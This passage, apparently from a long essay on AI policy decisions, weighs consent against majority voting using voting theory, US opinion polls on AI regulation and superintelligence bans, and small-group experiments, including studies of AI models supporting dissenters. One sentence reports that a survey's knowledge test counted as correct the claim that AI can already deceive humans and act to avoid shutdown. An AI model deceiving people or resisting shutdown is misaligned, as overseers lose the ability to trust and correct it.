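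Rae assumes that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. Under this assumption, a member of a ten-person committee gets their way about 62% of the time if six votes are needed, but only about 50% under unanimity. *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) proved Rae's result that simple majority is the best rule by this measure. Rae points out that Buchanan and Tullock themselves expected majority voting to have the lowest total cost in what look like similar circumstances.

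Rae acknowledges that the result depends on counting every disappointment equally. Someone who fears unwanted change more than unwanted stability would choose a stricter rule. Advocates of consent can reply that disappointments should not count equally, and that "cannot live with" is meant to pick out the ones that matter most. But nobody can veto the status quo, so the rule gives weight only to strong feelings against change.

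In a later essay, Rae puts this objection in moral terms. A rule under which nobody can lose anything without agreeing to it would let a rich person keep a twenty-seventh fur coat while someone else's sick child goes hungry. The child's family cannot compensate the rich person if it has nothing to offer. The comparable case in AI governance is a person who is harmed by a company's AI system but cannot afford to pay the company to stop using it.

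### When members vote strategically

All the calculations so far assume that people vote according to their own judgment. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed why a rational person might not do so under a unanimity rule. A juror who privately thinks the defendant is innocent can change the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. But if they all do, they have presumably seen signs of guilt, and the lone doubter is probably mistaken. The juror therefore has a reason to vote to convict despite the doubt.

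When several jurors reason like this, a unanimous verdict no longer means that they all found the evidence convincing. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) summarises the model as predicting that unanimity increases both convictions of the innocent and acquittals of the guilty.

The effect is large in the group of ten. Suppose that right and wrong changes are equally common and equally important, and that each person is again right 70% of the time. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by voting differently, a person who privately judges a change to be wrong still votes for it about 79% of the time. Under unanimity, the group then adopts 52% of right changes and 20% of wrong ones. The six-vote rule adopts 85% of right changes and 4.7% of wrong ones, so unanimity loses its main advantage, protection against wrong changes.

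People in a real group are unlikely to calculate these probabilities, but a cruder version of the reasoning is familiar. Someone with a doubt sees nine people who seem content and concludes that they must know something. If some of the nine are quiet for the same reason, their silence is much weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

### What changes when people can talk first

Jurors normally discuss a case before they vote, and so do people at a consultation. Coughlan adds a straw poll, a non-binding vote whose result everyone sees before the real one. If the members all want the same thing, they have no reason to mislead each other. At the table of ten, everyone might learn that seven private judgments favour the licence, and then all ten would vote for it. Unanimity then gives the same results as the six-vote rule. An earlier version of the paper, Coughlan (1997), finds that when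 honest voting is rational, unanimous verdicts lead to fewer errors than any alternative.

Members stop reporting their evidence honestly when they are known to want different things. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) illustrates this with three jurors who each hold one piece of evidence. A cautious juror will convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, while a less cautious one will convict if any of them does. The jurors report their evidence to one another, then vote.

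Suppose a less cautious juror holds evidence of innocence. Under unanimity, reporting it truthfully makes a difference only if the other two both report guilt and at least one of them is cautious. In that situation the less cautious juror wants a conviction and so has a reason to lie. Lying carries no risk, because if the others' evidence points to innocence, the juror can still veto a conviction by voting to acquit.

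Under majority rule the same lie is risky, because the other two jurors may both be of the less cautious type and both hold evidence of innocence. All three would then want an acquittal if they knew the facts, but the false report persuades the other two to convict, and the liar's one vote cannot stop them. If each piece of evidence is right 70% of the time, this risk is enough to keep the less cautious juror honest as long as the chance that any given other juror is cautious is below about 57%. If the evidence is right 90% of the time, the limit rises to about 74%.

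The general theorem is that unanimity can support full honesty only if everyone knows that the members share the same preferences. Every other rule allows full honesty whenever unanimity does, but the reverse does not hold. The theorem also implies that asking people to declare their interests before the discussion can make them less candid about the facts, since under majority rule they are honest partly because they don't know what the others want.

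The consent rule gives every member a veto. Suppose a keen supporter of licensing knows of a country where licences drove small firms out of the market. Mentioning it could lead the one undecided member to object and block the proposal. Keeping quiet is safe, because the supporter can still object later if the discussion turns up something worse. Withholding evidence in this way would lead a group to adopt wrong options rather than reject right ones.

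The prediction depends heavily on whether people can prove what they say. The jurors' reports are cheap talk, meaning that nobody can check them. If members can produce documents or data, unanimity may do better than other rules at bringing out the evidence, because a sceptic with a veto can treat missing evidence as a bad sign. Participants in a public consultation are usually closer to cheap talk, since they bring experience and opinions and have no time to check each other's claims. Organisers could have experts on hand to check them. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), an article on Feddersen's work, also raises the possibility that people have motives other than those in the model. For example, someone who dislikes lying will mention the small firms anyway.

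In *Putting Your Ballot Where Your Mouth Is*, Gerardi and Yariv (2004) find that when a group can use any form of communication, every voting threshold from two votes up to all but one allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. Unanimity allows only some of them.

Suppose a mediator hears each member's information in private and then advises all ten to vote the same way. If the rule requires nine votes or fewer, no single member can change the result by ignoring the advice, so nobody has a reason to. Under unanimity, one member can block a recommended proposal, so the group can adopt it only if every member still prefers adoption after hearing the recommendation.

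The equivalence means that a group needing six votes and a group needing nine can reach the same outcomes in equilibrium, though they may not usually do so. Some of these equilibria require people to vote for an option they dislike because they expect everyone else to vote for it. Still, the equivalence makes raising the requirement from nine votes to a unanimous ten look different from raising it from six to nine. *Deliberative Voting*, a later version of the paper, notes that 30 US states let some civil juries decide by majorities ranging from two-thirds to seven-eighths. In the theory, all of these rules allow the same outcomes as simple majority rule.

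Rae reached a similar conclusion with a different argument: if agreement by all but one is enough, someone can lose without consenting, so the special justification for unanimity no longer applies. In the table model, letting a table overrule a single objector would raise the share of tables that pass the licence from 5.6% to 24%, and the share that pass the accident form from 60% to 91%.

A group can also combine the veto with a majority vote, so that a proposal passes if most people vote for it and nobody vetoes it. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) shows that this rule is better for everyone than the usual forms of unanimity. Somebody with a mild doubt can vote no without blocking the proposal, so the vote count shows how many people have doubts, and anyone who could not accept the result can still veto it. This helps the group use its information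 but does little for options with many determined objectors. The licence would still fail at about 95% of tables, and the accident form, which passes easily by consent, would almost never get a majority.

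## Opinion surveys: which AI governance options are unpopular or strongly opposed

An AI policy's chance of passing a small group that decides by consent depends on how many people could not accept it, which opinion surveys roughly indicate. Polls of Americans in 2025 and 2026 found majority support for several drastic options, including a pause on advanced AI development. Most options with few supporters would leave AI companies largely to regulate themselves.

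### Safety testing and liability

Safety testing is popular with US adults. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 of them in June 2026. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 89% supported making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, 89% supported independent review before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

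Support drops somewhat when people see the case against a proposal. In the same month, the AI Policy Institute, a US research group, polled 1,007 likely voters and gave them a short argument on each side of most proposals. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 71% supported a bill requiring safety tests before release and 13% opposed it, while 59% supported government testing for national-security risks and 23% opposed it.

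In the summer of 2025, University of Maryland researchers also presented 1,202 adults with arguments on both sides. A majority found convincing the argument that requiring companies to disclose how they trained their decision-making AI would be government overreach, but 74% still favoured requiring them to disclose this to the government on request. People can evidently find an objection convincing without objecting themselves, which matters for a rule that counts only objectors.

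Public opinion on company liability is harder to assess. The AI Policy Institute offered voters an option that would make users responsible for all illegal activity and impose no new regulation on the producers of AI models. Only 8% preferred it to mandatory safety measures, but voters may have rejected the lack of regulation rather than the freedom from liability.

### Pausing development and banning superintelligence

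The best-known poll on stopping AI development comes from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. It also reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed it. People rated each approach separately, so at least 37% supported both.

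The pollsters also asked about "superhuman AI", which they described as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop it. Another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe.

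The Future of Life Institute has an interest in these results. It released them with a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and quoted its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95% covers everyone who did not choose development "as quickly as possible", including about 11% who were happy for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

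Pollsters with no obvious stake in the matter have found similar unease. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A YouGov poll in July found 63% and 2%. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarises another September poll as finding that Americans want to slow development, not stop it.

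The most direct test concerns a bill announced that month by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, and that 63% of Republicans were in favor.

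A permanent ban combined with a pause is among the most drastic AI policies, and it is popular according to these figures. If a consent rule removed it, a minority would have overruled the majority. That may be a serious fault, but it is different from filtering out an unpopular option.

But support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between pairs of options. These included a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves that such systems would be safe, and "guardrails", meaning mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models.

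| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

At least 29% of voters must have preferred guardrails to the ban, and the ban to no regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets support for a ban mainly as a rejection of having no rules. This seems right, and it makes the ban a common second choice. If a small group blocks a ban and agrees on nothing else, the status quo remains, which many of these voters like least. If guardrails are also available, they lose little by blocking the ban.

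### Options with few supporters

Most people reject industry self-regulation, though it is a mild option. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 24% preferred standards that companies write and check themselves, while 62% preferred standards set by the government. Similarly, 22% preferred voluntary government testing, while 65% preferred compulsory review. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought the regulations AI companies propose are designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protect the public.

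The AI Policy Institute's position may have influenced how it described the choices. Its *New Polling* says that part of the institute's purpose is to persuade policymakers and the public that AI urgently needs public oversight. But the margins are wide, and Verasight's results are in the same direction.

Opinion is more divided on whether the federal government should stop states from passing their own AI laws. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens in the spring and found 31% in favour, 40% against and 30% unsure. Support was lower, at 16%, in an AI Policy Institute poll that also offered two alternatives: letting states regulate indefinitely or only until Congress acts.

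Legal rights for AI systems also lack majority support. In 2023, 71% of Americans agreed that sentient AI (AI capable of feeling) would deserve respect, but only 38% supported giving it legal rights. A proposal to forbid cruelty to such systems might therefore be more popular than one to let them own property, although both are forms of legal protection.

The AI Policy Institute did not ask about open release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model. The closest questions concerned foreign access: 64% supported export controls on AI software and hardware for countries such as China and Russia, and 70% supported security requirements to keep proprietary AI technology away from foreign governments. People with these views may well dislike open release, since it gives foreign governments the same access as everyone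 else. But the questions left out the benefits of open release, such as letting outside researchers inspect a model, so the answers are a poor guide to how people would judge it.

If an unpopular option is correct, it is more likely to be in this group than among the proposals for a pause. Someone who believes that companies understand the technology best, and that government rules would slow medical progress, may think the public is wrong about self-regulation. A consent rule favors that person if self-regulation is already in place. In mid-2026 the US government was testing advanced models by agreement with the companies. If a deliberating group failed to agree on compulsory review, this voluntary arrangement would stay in place, even though only about one in five voters preferred it.

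### Estimated objector shares

Some pollsters publish the share of people who "strongly oppose" a policy, which can serve as a rough proxy for the objector share. The table below applies the formula from the voting model to four policies. The figures for the first two come from Verasight, the third from YouGov, and the fourth from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked 1,330 adult citizens in early 2026 about building new data centres in their area.

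| Policy | Support | Strongly oppose | Chance of passing a table of ten by consent | Chance of getting six votes of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety-test results | 89% | 2.9% | 75% | Almost certain |
| Federal government may block a risky release | 80% | 6% | 54% | 97% |
| Federal government stops states from regulating AI | 31% | 23% | 7% | 6% |
| Companies build new data centres locally | 21% | 31% | 2% | 1% |

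The two unpopular policies would nearly always fail under either rule. Consent makes far more difference to the power to block a risky release, which has 80% support but would fail at almost half the tables. The requirement to publish test results would fail at a quarter of the tables, even though hardly anyone strongly opposes it.

Common Dreams reports only total opposition to the proposed pause and ban, which is 25%. If every opponent objected, the proposal would pass at 5.6% of tables, but not all of them would. Strong opponents made up about 27% of those who opposed publishing test results and about 63% of those who opposed local data centres. If the proportion for the pause and ban is in that range, between 7% and 16% of voters strongly oppose it. If only they objected, it would pass at between 18% and 50% of tables. Under the six-vote rule, it would pass at 81% of tables.

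The pause would almost certainly pass at one or more of 44 tables, but if most tables had to approve it, it would have at most a 50% chance.

Consent treats an unpopular option better than majority rule does when the option has few supporters but also few strong opponents. None of these four policies fits that description. Pollsters rarely ask about options that do, such as a standard form for reporting AI accidents, because the results wouldn't be newsworthy. The polls therefore provide more evidence about the popular options that consent removes than about the obscure ones it might save.

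### Why strong opposition is an imperfect measure

The estimates may be too pessimistic, because people can strongly oppose a policy and still be able to live with it. Americans live with many laws they strongly oppose, and someone who reports strong opposition in a private survey may not want to stop nine strangers from agreeing. But people with weaker views may also object. Someone who mildly opposes a data centre may refuse to accept it after learning that it would be next to their house. If a third of the people unsure about stopping state AI laws became objectors, the chance of a table accepting the policy would fall from 7% to 2%.

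Wording also changes the answers. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, but that question included no counterargument or rival option. Only 21% chose the ban on more powerful systems when the alternative was guardrails, although the ban imposed a rather similar condition. In another question, 57% chose to keep new data centres out of their community when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the alternative included guardrails. If support can move by 19 points or more, strong opposition can probably move too.

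Small errors in survey estimates matter most for options that very few people strongly oppose. Given Verasight's sample size, the true share strongly opposed to publishing test results could easily be 2% or 4% rather than 2.9%, which would make the chance of passing a table 82% or 66%, respectively. Verasight's published answers also add up to 100% without a neutral or "not sure" category, so its support figures probably include people with no real opinion.

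*Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) argues that polls indicate only broadly how the public would judge particular proposals. Discussion may also change people's minds, as it did in Taiwan. The estimates are good enough to distinguish a policy that 3% strongly oppose from one that 31% strongly oppose, but not to rank the pause against the power to block a release. The estimates are also for Americans, and small groups in other countries could divide quite differently.

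### Public and expert opinion

The few comparisons of experts and the public that use the same questions do not show a simple split. If the two groups disagreed sharply, a popular policy might look mistaken and an unpopular one correct.

For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until it is controllable and safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe this have an obvious reason to be cautious, so the link between knowledge and caution is partly a product of the test.

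In the same survey, 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group the report lists. Among technology workers in general, 39% did. But AI workers supported heavily regulated development most, so at least a few of them supported both. The sample of 2,000 ordinary adults probably included few AI workers, so the 52% is imprecise. MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* put the same statements to the public and to technology experts, and both groups supported government regulation.

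Some people who work in AI want to go further. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the US government to back an international slowdown. They chose to sign, so their number is not evidence of what most of their colleagues think. But they may lose money if development slows, which makes their support more telling than that of people with nothing at stake.

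Experts may be more sceptical than the public about legal protection for AI, but surveys asked the two groups different questions. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of over 500 US law professors in which just over 6% thought some AI counts as a person under the law. The paper uses this as evidence about existing law. A professor who thinks current law does not treat any AI as a person could still support changing the law or protecting AI in some other way.

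Neither group's opinion settles which policies are correct. AI researchers know more about how models behave, but the case for a pause also depends on whether China would join it and on how to weigh delayed medical treatments against a lower risk of disaster. Technical training helps little with either question. Many researchers also earn their living from the work that a pause would stop.

Ordinary voters have less money at stake but also less information. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Voters' views on AI may also come from the same few news stories. If so, 68% support for a pause is much weaker evidence than it would be if each person had reached their view independently.

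## Laboratory experiments on small groups

If most people are wrong about an AI policy, those who are right have to persuade the others in their group. Psychologists have measured how often this works by giving small groups problems with known answers. One person who has solved a logic puzzle nearly always convinces the rest. Persuasion fails much more often when the evidence is split among the members and nobody can prove the answer.

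### Hidden profiles

Suppose three people must choose between a licence for training large AI models and voluntary testing. There are seven reasons for the licence and four for voluntary testing, all equally good, but none of the three people knows all eleven.

| | Reasons for the licence | Reasons for voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows | 1 | 4 |
| Each person alone knows | 2 | 0 |
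| Each person's total | 3 | 4 |
| The group's total | 7 | 4 |

Each person knows three reasons for the licence and four for voluntary testing, and so prefers voluntary testing. If they told each other everything, they would have seven reasons for the licence and still only four for testing, and would choose the licence. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by pooling what each of them alone knows.

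In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had university students in Ohio read about three candidates for student president and then choose one in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. In 18 groups, every member read all the information, and 83% of these groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and 18% of these groups chose A.

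The members of every group together held all the information, so discussion could have corrected the mistake. The experimenters had also warned them that others might have read different information. Yet among students with partial information, support for A fell from about 23% before the discussion to 19% afterward.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by how many people are able to mention each fact. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, then in a group of ten, a fact that everyone knows has a 97% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one person knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. In a public consultation, everyone has read the organisers' briefing, but perhaps only one participant has worked in a hospital that uses AI to sort patients. The others may never hear what that person learned there.

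In 25 groups, three members initially favoured one candidate and the fourth favoured another. None of these groups adopted the lone member's choice. The seven groups that chose A despite the scattered information all started with at least two members who favoured A.

Later experiments mostly confirm the main result. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles in a meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden than when everyone had all the information. Larger groups typically talked longer and spent a greater share of the discussion on what everyone already knew, without necessarily deciding better. Tables of ten are larger than most of the groups in these experiments, so they may do no better.

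### How disagreement helps

Groups find the hidden answer more often if their members disagree at the start. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose an airline pilot unanimously from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others had four good and six bad. In most groups, each member saw only part of this information, which made the best candidate look slightly worse than the rest. The experimenters asked each person privately for a preference and then formed groups with different mixes of opinion.

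| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 42 | 62% |
| All three have the full information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, mainly because it made people talk more. Groups that disagreed spent about 26 minutes in discussion and mentioned 71% of the available information. Groups that agreed from the start spent 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one of the groups that agreed, members stated their preferences, found that they matched, and stopped without exchanging any information.

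It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other. So a single dissenter may be enough to make a group look harder, which is a point in favour of rules that give a dissenter some power. Under majority rule, two members who agreed could have outvoted the third within a minute. But every group decided unanimously, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the unanimity rule.

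The lone advocates of the right pilot did far better than the lone members in Stasser and Titus's groups. One likely reason is that the experimenters told participants that one candidate was clearly the best and offered them a chance to win a CD voucher for choosing that candidate. People discussing AI policy do not usually believe that the right answer is already available to their group.

Groups seem more likely to find a correct answer when they believe they can. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery and met to discuss it. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, and others believed they did not. When the crucial clues were divided among members, the groups that thought the case was solvable identified the culprit about twice as often as the others. An organiser who introduces AI licensing as a matter of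 opinion may therefore discourage participants from looking for relevant facts.

### Demonstrable answers

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied problems whose answers people can prove to each other. With such problems, a group usually adopts the right answer if even one member has it, a pattern known as "truth wins". According to Laughlin and Ellis (1986), this requires that the members accept the same system of reasoning and have enough information to solve the problem. Those who are wrong must also be able to recognise the right answer when somebody explains it, and the person who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

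In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave Swiss students this puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda. Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is a married person looking at an unmarried one, and if she isn't, Paul is. Most people think it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

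Working alone, 22% of the students solved the puzzle. After discussing it in groups of three to five, 63% gave the right answer. Eleven groups included somebody who had solved it alone, and all eleven adopted the right answer. In five of them, one person won over a majority that had agreed on the wrong answer. Confidence does not explain this well, since in four of the eleven groups the most confident member had not solved the puzzle alone.

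The researchers left out a twelfth group, which rejected the right answer even though a member had found it. Its members followed the logic but argued that widowers and people in civil unions might count as neither married nor unmarried. A discussion of AI policy has many more places where people can dispute the categories. Two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is "dangerous" or what counts as "training".

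Somebody also has to say the right answer aloud. Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment by Aramovich and Larson (2013) in which the only person in a group with the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves because they were not confident. In Claidière, Trouche and Mercier's *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, the surprising answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. A consultation that publishes vote counts without the arguments would probably lose most of the effect of arguing.

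In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked a live audience of 5,180 people factual questions whose answers nobody in the room could prove, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The participants first answered alone. Then 280 groups of five discussed each question for a minute and agreed on an answer. The average of the groups' answers was 49% more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's individual answers. According to Delaware Public Media, the groups most often said they had reached agreement by sharing arguments and reasoning together.

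This suggests that having to agree doesn't necessarily make a group less accurate, even after a very short discussion. But people who disagree about a height can settle on a number in between, which is often closer to the truth. A ban on some use of AI has no obvious midpoint, and a compromise may be worse than either side's proposal. People deciding on AI rules may also stand to lose a business, unlike people estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower.

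### Conformity and minority influence

People sometimes go along with a group even when they can see that it is wrong. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. About three-quarters of the 123 participants gave in at least once. Across all participants, about 37% of answers on those rounds were wrong, compared with under 1% for people who judged the lines without this pressure.

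Participants conformed about a quarter as often when one other person in the room gave the right answers. They also conformed much less when they wrote their answers in private.

A supporter of an unpopular option is more likely to have an ally at a table of ten if more of the population favours that option. If 5% of the population favours it, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine people does too. The chance rises to 61% if the share is 10%, and to 87% if it is 20%. Organisers who spread a small minority evenly across the tables will leave most of its members without an ally.

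Objectors may conform too, since the only person who cannot live with a proposal has to say so in front of nine others who apparently can. But someone who expects a policy to close their firm has much more reason to speak up than a student who loses almost nothing by giving a false answer about the length of a line.

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) tested whether a minority can influence a majority. They showed blue slides to groups of four participants and two people working for the experimenters. When those two called every slide green, the participants called about 8% of the slides green, compared with about 1% when the two did so only two-thirds of the time. The consistent minority, which was wrong, therefore had some influence, though much less than Asch's majorities.

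Moscovici later argued that a majority tends to produce compliance, in which people agree outwardly but keep their own opinion. A minority, he argued, leads people to check the evidence, so it can change their minds even if they do not admit it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues drew on this argument when they predicted that dissent would help groups find a hidden profile. They also drew on Charlan Nemeth's argument that minority dissent leads people to consider options that neither side has proposed.

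Wood and colleagues (1994) tested this distinction in a meta-analysis of 97 studies. Minorities had the most influence on answers they would not see, particularly on questions related only indirectly to what they had argued. They had less influence on people's private opinions about the issue itself and on what people said in public. For example, someone who hears one person argue for AI licensing may still oppose it but become more favourable to safety audits.

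A public decision by consent can miss changes in participants' private opinions. A participant who is privately half persuaded may still repeat the objection that blocks the proposal, and another may keep quiet about a serious objection. A private questionnaire after the discussion, including a question about what each person could live with, would help detect both cases.

### Experiments that vary the decision rule

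Most of these experiments used one decision rule throughout. Others compared rules, and the simplest of these supports the voting model's prediction that strict rules make groups less accurate. In *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, each person saw a noisy display and voted on whether it contained a signal. Groups of five or seven performed best when a simple majority was enough, and worse as the required majority rose.

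Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory that unanimity gives jurors a reason to vote against their own evidence. Groups of three or six had to work out which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. In each jar, seven of the ten balls matched the jar's colour, so the one ball each participant saw had a 70% chance of indicating the right jar. In groups that needed unanimity to reach the equivalent of a guilty verdict, participants whose ball pointed to innocence voted for guilt between about a third and half of the time.

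That is roughly what the theory predicts for individuals. The theory also predicts that when verdicts must be unanimous, larger juries will convict more innocent people. But in the experiment, groups of six made this error less often than groups of three. When the experimenters let participants hold a straw poll first, most reported their evidence honestly.

Goeree and Yariv (2011) let people talk more freely in a similar task, with groups of nine deciding by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Some participants had the same interests as their group, while others earned more from one verdict than the other. Without communication, the rules led to clearly different results. When participants could exchange messages, the differences shrank and the groups decided better under every rule. Participants were mostly truthful about their evidence, even when their interests conflicted.

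If the same holds at a public consultation, the choice between majority rule and unanimity matters less than it does in theory. But the experimenters assigned the participants' interests and paid them modest sums. Participants who learned that the evidence pointed the other way could change their vote without giving up a conviction or a livelihood. The jar experiments also tested voting for or against a verdict rather than consent.

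The decision rule can also influence who speaks. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) asked 94 groups of five people to agree on how a society should redistribute income. They varied the number of women in each group and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. In most of the mixed groups, women spoke for less than three-quarters as long as men. The gap disappeared in groups with few women that had to be unanimous, and in groups with many women that decided by majority.

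A likely explanation is that a group needs everyone's agreement under unanimity, so it has to listen to members it could otherwise outvote. The outnumbered members in this study were women, not people with an unpopular opinion. If the result carries over to opinions, a veto would help a minority get its proposal heard, but other members could use their own vetoes to reject it. Unanimity was not always better for women, since they did well under majority rule when there were many of them in the group.

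Two experiments used political questions on which participants already had views. Setälä, Grönlund and Herne (2010) had 135 people in Finland discuss, in 12 groups, whether the country should build another nuclear power station. Some groups decided by secret ballot, while others wrote a common statement. Participants learned about nuclear power under both procedures, and the differences between the procedures were fairly small. With about six groups per procedure, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

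Writing a common statement is also a different task from making a consent decision. A group that disagrees about building the power station can write a statement that everyone can sign by listing the arguments on both sides, without eliminating or choosing any option.

Caluwaerts and Deschouwer (2014) had 83 Dutch-speaking and French-speaking Belgians discuss the country's future in nine groups. Some groups mixed the two languages, and the groups decided under different rules. The researchers rated the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their positions and how much respect they showed. The mixed groups scored higher than the single-language groups, which suggests that people can deliberate well with members of a group they distrust. The decision rule also affected the ratings, but nine groups spread over several combinations of rule and language are too few to determine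 how much of the difference was due to the rule. A respectful discussion can also end in the wrong decision.

### AI support for dissenters

If dissent helps a group but dissenters are reluctant to speak, the group could appoint somebody to disagree. Human devil's advocates improve decisions in some experiments. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used them made better choices than groups that discussed the problem freely, but also had more personal conflict. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people who argue for a view they do not hold can also be unconvincing. The paper cites an experiment in which an AI model played devil's advocate and helped groups predict risk better under some conditions.

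*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of using AI to support a dissenter. The 96 Korean participants worked in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose a team leader in one task and a contractor in the other. Instructions encouraged the seniors to prefer the safe option and the junior to prefer a bold one. The seniors decided whether the junior would receive a bonus.

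Every group did one task without AI and one with an AI model that joined the text chat and posted after every eight messages. The model questioned the emerging majority view with arguments of its own. In half of the groups, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. This was meant to let the junior dissent without the others knowing that a member of the group had dissented.

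| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI's own counterarguments made juniors more satisfied, and some said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out. By contrast, when juniors could send relayed messages, they typed somewhat more but felt less safe and less influential. Neither method did much to help the minority prevail, since about 80% of decisions overall matched the seniors' preference.

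The seniors discounted the relayed messages because they thought a machine had written them. One said "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it", and another said its words carried less weight because it was not a person. The juniors then watched the group dismiss their own ideas. A position paper on the same experiment, *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026), adds that powerful members may argue against the AI to strengthen their own position.

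The seniors' reaction was less unreasonable than it seems, because the researchers had not told them that the AI might be passing on a colleague's view. An argument's merit doesn't depend on who makes it, but when a group decides by consent, an objection that someone cannot live with a proposal matters only if that person is a member. An organiser could tell everyone that some of the AI's messages come from participants, without naming them. This would give up the secrecy that Lee and colleagues wanted, but a consent process has to reveal that an objection exists anyway.

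The results are also tentative. Only 12 juniors used each form of AI support. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment could measure whether the minority's view prevailed but not whether it was right. The AI was GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models. A better model might produce stronger arguments, but people who ignore it because it is an AI would still do so. At a citizens' table nobody controls anyone else's pay, so participants may need less protection than the juniors did.

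### When a correct minority survives

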